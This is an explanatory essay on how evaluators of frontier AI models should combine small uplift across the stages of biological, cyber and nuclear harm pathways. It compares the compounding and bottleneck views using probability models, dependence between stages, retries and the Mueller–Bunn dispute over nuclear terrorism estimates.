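# Whether small AI uplift at many stages adds up: setting evaluation thresholds for long harm pathways

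## Pathways, uplift and the two views

Companies that build the most capable AI models test whether their models could help someone cause large-scale harm, for example with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. Such harm usually takes many stages of work, and a model may help a little with several stages without helping enough to get the user through any of them. Testers must decide how much help is too much, which depends on how help at separate stages adds up. Specialists disagree about this. Some argue that small gains multiply into a large increase in the chance of success. Others argue that only help with the hardest stage counts, because someone who fails there gains nothing from help with the others.

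### Why analysts divide a harm into stages

A pathway is the sequence of stages an actor must complete to cause a given harm, and a stage is a part that can succeed or fail. Before people worried about AI in cybersecurity, the defence company Lockheed Martin described a typical attack in seven stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, builds on that scheme because the stages give defenders a common vocabulary and show them where they can interrupt an attack. For biology, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar "biorisk chain" that runs from a malicious intention and an idea, through design and production, to release.

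Biological risk gives a further reason to assess stages separately. As Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, the modern record contains practically no successful sophisticated biological attacks, so nobody can check an estimate for the whole pathway against events. Single stages are easier to assess because an evaluator can set volunteers a harmless stand-in task, or ask specialists about one step they know well. The obstacles also differ. Some are a lack of information, some are a lack of materials and equipment, and others are a lack of tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by doing or from a mentor. A language model does not help equally with all of these, and one overall score would hide the difference.

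An evaluator who divides a pathway into stages must also state where the pathway begins and ends, because two evaluators who choose different boundaries are measuring different pathways. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, leaves some possible later steps out of its chains and recommends that every evaluator specify the scope.

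### A two-stage example

Suppose 2,000 people attempt a pathway with two stages, preparation and execution, using the tools they already have. Half of them complete the preparation, and 20 of those 1,000 complete the execution. The stage probability is the chance of completing a stage for someone who has completed the earlier ones. Here it is 50% for preparation and 2% for execution, so the chance of completing the whole pathway is 1%.

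These figures form the baseline, the chance of success without the AI system. A baseline is hard to interpret unless the evaluator specifies which tools it allows. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues for using the most easily accessible alternative as the baseline, which in that case is the internet.

If the same 2,000 people have an AI model, 1,500 complete the preparation, and 3% of those, or 45 people, complete the execution. The uplift ratio, which is the chance of success with AI divided by the baseline chance, is 1.5 at each stage. End-to-end uplift, the same ratio for the whole pathway, is 2.25, because more people reach the second stage and those who reach it are more likely to complete it.

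| | Baseline | With AI | Rise in percentage points | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 50% | 75% | 25 | 1.5 |
| Execution | 2% | 3% | 1 | 1.5 |
| Whole pathway | 1% | 2.25% | 1.25 | 2.25 |

Each stage probability is conditional on completing the earlier stages. People who finish the preparation are probably more capable than those who only begin it, so an estimate for execution that ignored this would be too low. Anterola and colleagues note that multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the exact probability of completing the whole pathway, without assuming that the stages are independent.

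Execution is the bottleneck here, the stage that most limits success. If the model had made success at preparation certain and left execution unchanged, all 2,000 people would have reached the second stage and 40 would have succeeded, so help with preparation can at most double the total. Raising the success rate for execution from 2% to 20%, with no help on preparation, would have produced 200 successes.

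A threshold is the test result at which a developer or regulator requires further safeguards. If a developer set the threshold at an uplift ratio of 2, the model in the table would fall below it at each stage but above it for the whole pathway.

### Points, ratios and the number who try

The same help can look large or small depending on the measure. In the table, the model adds 25 percentage points to preparation and one to execution, yet each gain multiplies the number of final successes by 1.5. Righetti (2025) gives a more realistic case in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the research organisation GovAI on attacks by individuals and very small groups. Righetti estimates how many more people could produce a virus if a future AI system coached them through laboratory work and attack planning. The share would rise from about 20% to 40% among people with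 doctorates in laboratory biology, and from about 1% to 11% among people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. The doctorate holders would gain twice as many percentage points, but their share would only double, while the other group's would grow elevenfold.

An evaluator needs to measure uplift both as a ratio and in percentage points. Ratios can be multiplied along a pathway, unlike percentage points, but a ratio alone doesn't show whether the chance went from one in a million to two in a million or from 40% to 80%. State programmes and comparable groups start from a high baseline, so they may show little relative uplift, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that a modest gain for them could matter more in absolute terms. The review recommends that evaluators report each group of users separately. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes that developers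 publish the scores of people alone, the AI alone and the two together, along with the ratios and their margins of error.

The number of people who try is separate from uplift. Suppose the model in the example gave no useful help, but its reputation led 6,000 people to attempt the pathway, up from 2,000. Successes would rise from 20 to 60, more than in the table, even though the uplift ratio would be exactly 1. Anterola and colleagues separate the two effects by computing expected harm as the number of attempts per year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from a success. AI could change any of the three. Rodriguez and colleagues make a related distinction between "capability uplift", which brings sophisticated attacks within reach of more actors, and "throughput uplift", which increases the scale and speed of attacks.

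In Righetti's coaching scenario, the number of people able to engineer a virus rises from roughly 89,000 to 981,000. Righetti separately doubles the share of people without a laboratory-biology doctorate who would try in a given year, and leaves the share unchanged for those with one. These are one author's estimates, with wide uncertainty, and a controlled trial could check only some of them. Every participant has already agreed to attempt the task, so a trial can measure how much the model helps but not how many more people would try because of it.

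### The compounding view and the bottleneck view

On the compounding view, modest uplift at many stages multiplies into large end-to-end uplift. Righetti reports that many of the experts interviewed for the GovAI study saw no single step that blocks every attempt at epidemic terrorism today, or whose removal would make every attempt succeed. They described a "Swiss cheese" defence, in which each of several imperfect layers stops some attempts. Removing one layer raises the risk somewhat, and removing several can have a larger, multiplicative effect. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), which concerns a biological design model, supports this view by citing a mathematical argument by Sandberg and Nelson (2020). They argue that easing several steps in effect shortens the chain, assuming that actors and events follow a power law (many small cases and a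 few very large ones). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) add, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, that someone whom a model has helped past the early obstacles may be more likely to finish eventually than someone stuck at the start, even if neither has finished when the test ends. On the cyber side, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) found that none of the four main risk factors in its models clearly drove the total. This support is indirect, because those are factors of overall risk rather than stages of an attack. If the compounding view is right, risk may rise without any single decisive capability appearing, so an evaluator who looks for one may miss the increase.

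On the bottleneck view, AI matters only so far as it helps with the hardest stage. Peppin and colleagues argue this for biology. Information is an early part of the chain, and no harm follows until someone has produced and released an agent, which takes specialist training, equipment and materials that a chatbot does not provide. Better information therefore does little for a would-be attacker if information was never the obstacle. Anterola and colleagues argue that even very large gains at the stages that depend on information may do little for the overall chance of success while the physical and tacit-knowledge stages remain very unlikely to succeed. (Doubling the probability of success at any stage still doubles the overall probability, so their argument is strongest where people already complete the early stages easily and little remains to gain.) Rodriguez and colleagues define a bottleneck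 as a stage that presents significant hurdles to the attacker, judged by time, effort, knowledge and difficulty of scaling, and build tests of how far a model lowers those hurdles. In their account, the main danger is that AI will make far easier the stages that used to reserve complex attacks for well-resourced groups. A defender can learn little about that danger from a high score on an isolated hacking exercise.

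The two camps overlap. Righetti begins from a short list of three hard steps, and Anterola and colleagues multiply stage probabilities, as the compounding side does. They disagree partly about the formula, that is, whether the overall chance behaves like the product of the stage probabilities or is roughly as low as the lowest of them. The rest of the dispute is about facts, namely how many stages are hard and how long they will stay hard. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. Anthropic adds that cheaper and more standardised supplies may have lowered some material barriers too. Anterola and colleagues accept enough of this to call the protection from bottlenecks a time-limited assumption that needs continued monitoring.

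The choice between the views can reverse a decision about a model. Suppose a model has an uplift ratio of 1.3 at each of six stages. If every baseline is low enough to allow such a rise, end-to-end uplift is about 4.8. With the threshold at 2, a developer who tests only the hardest stage gets 1.3 and releases the model without further safeguards, whereas one who tests the whole pathway gets 4.8 and has to add them. The opposite error is also possible, where researchers lose access to a useful tool for no gain in safety. Anterola and colleagues want a biological threshold to respond only to uplift at the bottleneck stages, because a rule that counted gains at several stages, whether or not they were bottlenecks, could be triggered by easier access to information that changes nothing further along.

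### What thresholds do, and why most biological ones concern non-experts

Developers set out their thresholds in frontier safety policies, which explain how a company will keep the risks of its most advanced models acceptable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with such a policy. Anthropic describes the principle as an if-then commitment, meaning that if a model exceeds a certain level of capability, the developer must apply stricter safeguards, such as those against misuse and theft of the model.

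The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from an association of AI developers, explains why most biological thresholds name a capability. A risk threshold, which states an unacceptable likelihood or severity of harm as a number, would be more direct, but risk is very hard to measure. A compute threshold, which states an amount of processing power used in training, is easy to measure but a poor indicator of danger. A capability threshold is a compromise between the two. Someone must still show how much risk a given capability brings, and the disagreement about small gains arises at this step.

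Developers often have to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold without being certain. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might meet the company's "Critical" cybersecurity threshold, and gave this as one reason for the urgency of its work on monitoring and containment during training. In another announcement, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. It had assessed earlier models at "High", one level lower. Some policies also include lower warning levels. For example, Google DeepMind (2025) added "Tracked Capability Levels" in certain domains, in a framework announcement updated in April 2026.

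The biological thresholds mostly concern whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they have. According to the Frontier Model Forum, low-skilled actors are the only group for which developers fully agree that they should measure uplift. Lack of expertise has kept most people from posing such a threat, and a language model can offer specialised knowledge, troubleshooting and step-by-step instruction. Righetti adds that individuals and very small groups are worth studying because they are among the actors least able to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference. Several policies add a higher threshold for help to experts. The one in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns models that can replace scarce expertise, which the policy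 treats as a bottleneck by calling it the "primary barrier".

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its High biological threshold at "meaningful" help to "novice" actors, relative to the tools of 2021. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. The Frontier Model Forum explains that a fixed baseline may stop reflecting the real environment, but that a baseline that moves with the available tools can make each new model look harmless while absolute capability rises.

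The policies also do not settle whether help must come at one stage or may accumulate over several. The Forum's brief recommends "bottleneck assessments" of tasks ranging from generating ideas to releasing an agent. It then advises developers to consider how the capabilities interact and amplify one another, but gives no rule for combining them.

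## When small gains multiply and when the hardest stage decides

The compounding view and the bottleneck view both follow from the same formula for the chance of completing a pathway. They differ over its inputs and over whether the people who pass one stage are mostly the same ones who pass the next.

### The product rule

Let p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ be the stage probabilities of a pathway with n stages. As in the two-stage example, the chance of completing them all is the product:

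P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

An AI system multiplies each stage probability by an uplift ratio, which is u₁ at the first stage, u₂ at the second and so on. Dividing the new product by the old one cancels the baselines and leaves only the ratios:

end-to-end uplift = u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ

Ten stages with an uplift ratio of 1.2 each therefore give 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2. This is the arithmetic behind the compounding view. (The ratio per stage also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the pathway. Merging the ten stages into five pairs would give 1.44 for each pair and the same 6.2 overall.)

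Small gains at each step add up if the chain is long enough. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) examine how many steps a language model can carry out before it makes a mistake. If the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects itself, its chance of completing t steps without error is p to the power t. That chance falls to one half after ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p) steps. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% doubles this length from about 69 steps to about 138, and raises the chance of completing a 100-step task without error from 37% to 61%.

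### Headroom

A probability cannot exceed 1, so a stage with baseline success probability p can contribute an uplift ratio of at most 1 ÷ p. This limit is the stage's headroom. A stage that 90% of people complete without AI can contribute a ratio of at most about 1.11, while a stage that 5% complete can contribute up to 20.

Headroom limits the compounding example too. A stage can have a ratio of 1.2 only if its baseline is 0.83 or lower, so with ten such stages, at most 16% of people complete the whole pathway without AI. The whole pathway's headroom is 1 ÷ P, which equals the product of the headrooms at each stage. Two pathways with the same baseline therefore have the same total headroom, but how it is split across stages can differ greatly.

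Two pathways of five stages can have nearly equal baselines. In pathway A, four stages are easy, with a 0.9 probability of success each, and one is hard, at 0.05, which gives a baseline of 3.3%. In pathway B, all five stages have a probability of 0.5, which gives 3.1%.

| Change due to AI | Pathway A (0.9 four times, 0.05 once) | Pathway B (0.5 five times) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Every stage probability rises by a fifth, or to 1 if it would pass 1 | 6.0%, uplift 1.83 | 7.8%, uplift 2.49 |
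| Four stages become certain (in A, the easy ones) | 5.0%, uplift 1.52 | 50%, uplift 16 |
| One stage probability doubles (in A, the hard one) | 6.6%, uplift 2 | 6.3%, uplift 2 |

Pathway B behaves as the compounding view predicts. Raising every stage from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies the overall chance of success by 2.49, and the same help has the same effect at any stage. In pathway A, perfect help with all four easy stages raises the overall chance less than doubling the success rate at the hard stage would, because 95 of every 100 people who reach the hard stage still fail there. The bottleneck view therefore follows from the product rule whenever one stage has nearly all the room for improvement and the AI system does not help with that stage.

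An evaluator also has to define "a little help at every stage." In the table, it means that the chance of success rises by a fifth, but it could equally mean that the system prevents a fifth of the failures. The two definitions give the same result for pathway B, where failures fall from 50% to 40%, but very different results for pathway A. Preventing a fifth of the failures there raises the easy stages only from 0.9 to 0.92, but it raises the hard stage from 0.05 to 0.24, and end-to-end uplift is 5.2. A bottleneck protects against a system that cannot help with it, but a pathway with a bottleneck may be more sensitive than one without if the system can help at that stage.

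### If the same people pass every stage

The conditional probabilities in the product rule are hard to measure because the evaluator needs people who have already completed the earlier stages. Evaluators can more easily test each stage on a fresh group, giving everyone the output of the earlier stages. This measures a stand-alone rate, the share of all attempters who could pass that stage. Multiplying stand-alone rates gives the right answer only if the stages are independent, meaning that passing one stage does not change a person's chance of passing another.

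Suppose 1,000 people attempt pathway B and the stand-alone rate is 50% at every stage, but the same 500 people pass all five. Then 500 people complete the pathway, compared with 31 if the stages were independent. If AI raises every stand-alone rate to 60%, and the same 600 people pass every stage, 600 complete it. End-to-end uplift is therefore 1.2, compared with 2.49 under independence. In pathway A, the 50 people who can pass the hard stage are all among the 900 who can pass the easy ones, so 50 people finish. Helping people with the easy stages doesn't increase that number, but doubling the rate at the hard stage doubles it.

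This is perfect positive dependence, under which the chance of passing every stage equals the smallest stand-alone rate. If the stages are independent, the same calculation gives the product of the rates. The developer in the earlier six-stage example could report an uplift of 1.3 by assuming perfect dependence or 4.8 by assuming independence.

The product rule still holds under perfect dependence if the evaluator uses conditional probabilities. In pathway B, these probabilities are 0.5 for the first stage and 1 for the other four, because everyone who passes the first stage passes the rest. AI therefore cannot raise the conditional probabilities for the last four stages, although testing each of those stages separately would have shown an uplift ratio of 1.2.

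AI can add many successes even when the ratio is low. In pathway B, the system adds 47 successes per 1,000 people under independence but 100 under perfect dependence, because perfect dependence makes the baseline much higher.

### Partial dependence

Real pathways probably lie between these extremes. Engineers who study human error in nuclear power plants have long faced the same problem, since an operator who has made one mistake is more likely to make the next. Their most widely used method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), defines five levels of dependence. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, rewrite these levels as a single weighted average that gives the probability of a second failure after a first. At a weight of 0, this probability is the same as if the failures were independent, and at a weight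 of 100%, the second failure is certain.

The same average can also give the chance of success. At a weight of 50%, someone who has passed one stage of pathway B has a 75% chance of passing the next, halfway between the stand-alone rate of 50% and 100%. The table shows pathway B at each of the five weights, with AI raising the stand-alone rate at each stage from 50% to 60%.

| Dependence | Weight | Baseline | With AI | End-to-end uplift | Extra successes per 1,000 people |
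|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 3.1% | 7.8% | 2.49 | 47 |
| Low | 5% | 3.8% | 8.9% | 2.33 | 51 |
| Moderate | 14.3% | 5.3% | 11.2% | 2.10 | 59 |
| High | 50% | 15.8% | 24.6% | 1.55 | 88 |
| Complete | 100% | 50% | 60% | 1.20 | 100 |

If the threshold for the whole pathway is 2, the model crosses it at moderate dependence but not at high dependence. The assumed level of dependence, which is unstated in many assessments, can therefore determine whether a model crosses the threshold.

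Yang and Park point out that the originators of the weights gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them as data came in, yet practitioners have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park's own early estimates, from students who ran a simulated reactor, range from 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions. Each estimate rests on 12 to 16 participants, and in every listed pair at least one person failed both actions, so the range does not cover pairs with no shared failures. They conclude that a single level cannot represent the dependence between human actions. Failures in a control room also differ greatly from successes on a harm pathway, so the table is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

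The method also doesn't suit every pathway. *Human Failure Event Dependence*, a conference paper from Idaho National Laboratory, finds that THERP's "complete dependence" does not always match the greatest dependence that the laws of probability allow. In pathway A, for example, if an easy stage comes first, complete dependence implies that everyone who passes it also passes the rest, which gives a 90% chance of success. Only 5% of people can pass the hard stage, so the true maximum is 5%. This problem doesn't affect the table's averages for pathway B, because all its stages have the same stand-alone rate.

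The Idaho paper also discusses negative dependence, where passing one stage makes passing another less likely. Its example is an operator whose failure to start one pump makes them more likely to start the next. On a harm pathway, a fixed budget could have a similar effect, because an actor who spends most of the money on one stage has less for the next. The overall chance can then fall below the product of the stand-alone rates, even to zero. If five stages each have a stand-alone rate of 50%, the overall chance can be anywhere from 0 to 50%.

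### Sources of dependence

Shared skill is the most obvious source of correlation between stages. Anterola and colleagues note that a team that gets through one laboratory stage is more likely to get through the next, because both require the same tacit knowledge. They deal with this in their biological model by estimating stage probabilities separately for each type of actor, from novices to state programmes. In their cyber model, they use the same phase probabilities for every type of actor and neglect correlation between stages.

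Separate estimates matter because an average over a mixed population can be badly misleading. Suppose the 50% rate in pathway B comes from two groups of equal size: experienced people, who pass each stage 90% of the time, and novices, who pass each stage 10% of the time. About 295 of every 1,000 people complete the pathway, nearly all of them experienced. An AI system then raises the novices' rate from 10% to 30% at every stage and does nothing for the experienced group. The average stand-alone rate rises from 50% to 60%, so a test of any one stage again shows an uplift ratio of 1.2. The number who finish rises from 295 to 296, an end-to-end uplift of 1.004. Among novices alone, the chance of success rises 243-fold, from 1 in 100,000 to 243 in 100,000. Neither the product of the average stage uplifts nor their minimum is close to either figure. The compounding view is right about the novices,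 but a developer concerned with the total number of successes this year could still reasonably regard the change as negligible.

AI errors can also link the stages. If a user relies on the same model throughout, a mistaken assumption at one stage can carry over into later ones. Sinha and colleagues found a similar effect within models. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up, which required no outside knowledge or planning. The more mistakes the researchers inserted into the record of a model's earlier answers, the less accurate the model was at the hundredth turn. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models that reason at length before answering were not affected. Where the effect occurs, errors cluster in the same runs, so more runs are free of error than the average error rate would suggest.

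Long tasks can also depart from the simple product in the opposite direction. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether accuracy on repetitive tasks declines as it would with a constant, independent error rate. The results did not fit that pattern for any of the 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy was almost perfect on short sequences and then collapsed around a certain length. Multiplying out the error rate from short sequences would have overestimated accuracy on long ones, because that calculation ignores conditional probabilities and the model was less likely to get a late step right than an early one.

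A second model may catch fewer errors than a user expects. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models' answers and found that pairs of models often gave the same wrong answer. One pair with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. A user who checks one model's advice against another's can get the same wrong answer twice and take it to the next stage with more confidence.

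Persistence is a third source. People with plenty of time, money and determination can make more attempts at every stage, so the same people tend to get through each one.

It is hard to say how large the combined error can be, but Anterola and colleagues give one comparison. They multiplied estimated probabilities for the phases of a cyberattack by a moderately skilled group and got 8.4%. They also had a direct measurement of 60% for the same quantity, since Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed an entire simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts. They leave the sevenfold gap as an open question. Dependence between the phases may explain part of it, but so may the different scenarios, since the phase estimates come from a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized firm and the simulation was a takeover of a corporate network. The 60% figure also comes from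 only ten attempts.

### Stages at zero and repeated attempts

In the purest case of the bottleneck view, one stage has a probability of zero with or without AI, so the overall chance is zero whatever happens at the other stages. The uplift ratio is then undefined because it divides zero by zero. If AI raises that stage's probability from zero to even 1%, the pathway becomes possible, but the ratio is still undefined because the baseline is still zero. An evaluator has to report such a change in percentage points.

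A stage that is merely very hard is another matter, because people can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all of k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At the hard stage of pathway A, where p is 0.05, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success, and 45 attempts give a 90% chance. Allowing ten attempts at that stage alone would raise the chance of completing pathway A from 3.3% to 26%, but extra attempts would not help if p were zero.

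Retries can shrink the uplift from AI because they already raise the chance of success without it. Doubling the chance per attempt at the hard stage from 5% to 10% doubles the stage probability for someone who gets one try, but multiplies it by only 1.62 for someone who gets ten and by 1.10 for someone who gets 45. The same happens in pathway B. With three attempts at each stage, the baseline is already 51%, and raising the chance per attempt from 0.5 to 0.6 gives an end-to-end uplift of 1.40, compared with 2.49 for a single attempt. If a failure at any stage sends the actor back to the beginning, at least one of three attempts at the whole pathway succeeds only 9% of the time without AI, and uplift stays high, at 2.37. An evaluator therefore needs to know which failures an actor can easily recover from and try again, and which end the attempt, for example by leading to arrest.

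AI can also let an actor make more attempts by making each one faster or cheaper. If one attempt at a stage has a 5% chance of success, a second raises the overall chance to 9.75%, almost as much as doubling the chance of success on a single attempt would. A test that gives every participant the same number of attempts would not detect this gain.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, so it often overestimates the chance of eventually succeeding. Imagine that half the people who reach the hard stage of pathway A succeed 10% of the time, while the other half lack something essential and never succeed. The average chance per attempt is still 5%, but after 45 attempts each, only about half of all these people have passed, while the formula predicts 90%. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found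 this pattern when language models made many attempts at 128 mathematics problems. Success on each individual problem rose with the number of attempts as the formula predicts, but the average across all the problems rose much more slowly because a few had an extremely small chance of success per attempt. They also had difficulty telling such problems from impossible ones, since a limited number of samples cannot measure a chance smaller than about one in that number. An evaluator who sees no successes at a stage has the same difficulty, which matters because a persistent actor could eventually pass a very hard stage but not an impossible one.

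Someone who tries repeatedly must also be able to tell when an attempt has worked. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) begins its analysis of repeated attempts by language models with the explicit assumption that every answer can be checked perfectly. The results in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) indicate how much this assumption can matter. For 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly. A majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A user who can check the 15 answers therefore gains far more from them than one who can only pick the most common answer. If someone can't tell whether an early stage of a harm pathway has succeeded until much later, extra attempts at that stage may add little.

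Anterola and colleagues use the same reasoning for stages with alternative routes, where a person fails the stage only if every route fails. They treat two of the six stages in their biological chain this way and warn that giving such a stage a single small probability understates the risk. AI could relieve a bottleneck by opening another route, without making the existing one any easier. If a stage has one route with a 5% chance of success and AI opens an independent route with a 20% chance, the probability of passing the stage rises to 24%. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that whether real routes can substitute for one another to this degree is a contested judgement that may differ between types of actor.

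### When each view holds

The compounding view holds when several stages have substantial room for improvement, AI helps with many of them, the gains persist among people who have already passed the earlier stages, and no essential stage still has a zero chance of success. The view is weaker where actors can easily repeat every stage, because repeated attempts already raise their chance of success and leave less room for AI to improve it. Pathway B meets all these conditions when its stages are independent and actors get one attempt at each. It then resembles the "Swiss cheese" defence that many of Righetti's experts described.

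The bottleneck view can hold for two reasons. One stage may have nearly all the room for improvement, as in pathway A, while AI helps only with the others, which is how Peppin and colleagues describe biology. Alternatively, the same people may pass or fail every stage, and then help matters only if it raises the success rate of the hardest stage taken alone. The second reason is less reassuring because it implies that a larger share of attempts already succeed.

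Economics has the same pair of models. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) describes production in which a mistake in any of several tasks can spoil the result, and *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb) applies the idea to machines by multiplying the qualities of the tasks. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) studies AI in sequences of work using fixed-proportions production, in which the scarcest input limits output.

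Gans and Goldfarb add that automating one task changes the return to automating the others, and the same is true of a harm pathway. While the hard stage of pathway A stays at 5%, making success at the four easy stages certain adds 17 successes per 1,000 people. If a better model or cheaper equipment raises the hard stage to 50%, the same help with the easy stages adds 172. The uplift ratio from this help is 1.52 in both cases. A developer who dismissed this help as harmless because of the bottleneck would have to reconsider once the hard stage became easier, even if the help had not changed.

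## Dividing a pathway into stages

Pathways A and B came with their stages listed, but for a real harm someone has to choose the stages, and the number they choose can largely determine the result before anyone estimates a probability. The long dispute over whether terrorists could build and use a nuclear weapon is the clearest example.

### Twenty hurdles or three

The political scientist John Mueller considers the risk of nuclear terrorism very small. In *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, he examines the route that most experts find most plausible, in which a group steals nuclear material and builds its own bomb. He lists 20 obstacles that the group must overcome in sequence, including corrupting insiders, getting the material across borders, recruiting a team of specialists, keeping the work secret for months and smuggling the weapon to its target.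 If the group has a 50% chance of overcoming each obstacle, which Mueller describes as heavily biased in the terrorists' favour, an attempt has less than one chance in a million of succeeding. If the chance is one in three for each obstacle, which he calls somewhat more realistic, the attempt has about one chance in 3.5 billion.

In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2006) multiplies only three probabilities for each attempt. A group has a 20% chance of obtaining a weapon or nuclear material, averaged over four ways of trying. It then has a 40% chance of turning what it obtained into a working bomb, and a 70% chance of delivering and detonating that bomb. The product is 5.6%. Bunn also assumes two capable groups, each with a 30% chance of making an attempt in a given year, which gives a 3.4% chance of an attack per year and 29% over ten years. He offers these values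 as one plausible set and invites readers to substitute their own.

Per attempt, Bunn's result is about 59,000 times Mueller's more generous one and 195 million times the other. This gap does not mean that Bunn has a far higher opinion of terrorists' abilities, because the average of his three probabilities (the geometric mean, whose cube is 5.6%) is about 38%, which lies between Mueller's one in three and one in two. The table applies each chance to both lengths of list.

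| Chance at each stage | Three stages | Twenty stages |
|---|---|---|
| One in three | 3.7% | 1 in 3.5 billion |
| 38%, Bunn's average | 5.6% | 1 in 220 million |
| One in two | 12.5% | 1 in 1.05 million |

Nearly all of the gap comes from the number of stages. Mueller and Bunn both treat a middling chance of success as reasonable for a single stage, although Mueller's stages are much smaller pieces of work than Bunn's. To reach 5.6% over 20 hurdles, a group would need an 87% chance of success at each.

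Bunn warns that the choice of model structure typically introduces far more uncertainty than the values put into it. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, found that estimates of the likelihood of nuclear terrorism differ by up to nine orders of magnitude. Part of that spread arises because they list Mueller's one in three billion as an annual probability, although Mueller calculated it for a single attempt. They consider such estimates misleading and recommend using the models to find out where analysts disagree. One real disagreement is over building the bomb. Bunn gives this stage a 40% chance, while Mueller cites two Swiss physicists who concluded that a group without state backing could hardly do it. Anyone who agrees with the physicists should put the stage far below 40%, however many stages the model has.

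### Help at every hurdle

Raising the chance of success from one in three to one in two at each of 20 hurdles multiplies the overall chance by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. Mueller's two figures are different assumptions about the same terrorists, but someone who mistook them for the chances without and with some new aid would conclude that the aid had greatly increased the risk. Few people could tell by judgement alone whether a group would clear a given hurdle one time in three or one time in two.

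Real aid is unlikely to act so evenly. Technical advice might help with design and manufacture, and planning advice with logistics, but neither makes guards less alert or stops a bribed accomplice from going to the police. If, for five of the 20 hurdles, the aid raised the chance of clearing each one from one in three to one in two, the overall chance of success would be 7.6 times as high, or about one in 459 million. A claim that uplift compounds over a long pathway therefore needs evidence for every stage it counts. An average ratio from a few tested tasks is weak evidence about the others, particularly if the testers chose tasks where information matters most.

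### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on reasoning and AI risk, uses the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for the way that long lists push estimates too low. Jeff Kaufman, whose own forecast was one of Yudkowsky's examples, quotes the argument and answers it in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky finds three faults in the usual staged estimate:

- People multiply unconditional probabilities instead of the conditional ones that the product rule requires.
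- They overlook alternative ways of reaching a stage, so the list contains things that don't have to happen.
- They favour middling probabilities, and enough of those will bring any product close to zero. A sceptic therefore has a reason to add stages.

Yudkowsky adds that even people who know they should use conditional probabilities adjust them too little, because imagining a surprising success changes their minds less than seeing one. This objection applies to Mueller's calculation, which gives the last hurdle the same odds as the first. A group that has stolen nuclear material and moved it abroad unnoticed should do better at the remaining hurdles than a typical group at the start. The preference for middling values also has a large effect on a list this long. Someone who never gives any stage more than a 95% chance cannot get above 36% for 20 stages, even if success at all of them is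 nearly certain.

Kaufman, who forecast the chance that someone frozen after death would eventually be revived, replies that the estimates were conditional and the alternative routes too unlikely to matter, and reports having wanted a favourable answer. Kaufman concedes that people find it hard to imagine far enough ahead, and treats this as a reason to take such forecasts less seriously. But dividing a forecast into stages forces people to think through the work involved, which helps counter the common tendency to underestimate what a project will take. Businesses use the same method to predict how many people will complete every step towards a purchase, and in Kaufman's view it does much better than a single overall guess. That comparison is less useful to evaluators, because a business can count how many customers complete each step and nobody can do that for a rare attack. Kaufman's stronger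 reply is that Yudkowsky's two examples of failure are little evidence of how often the method fails.

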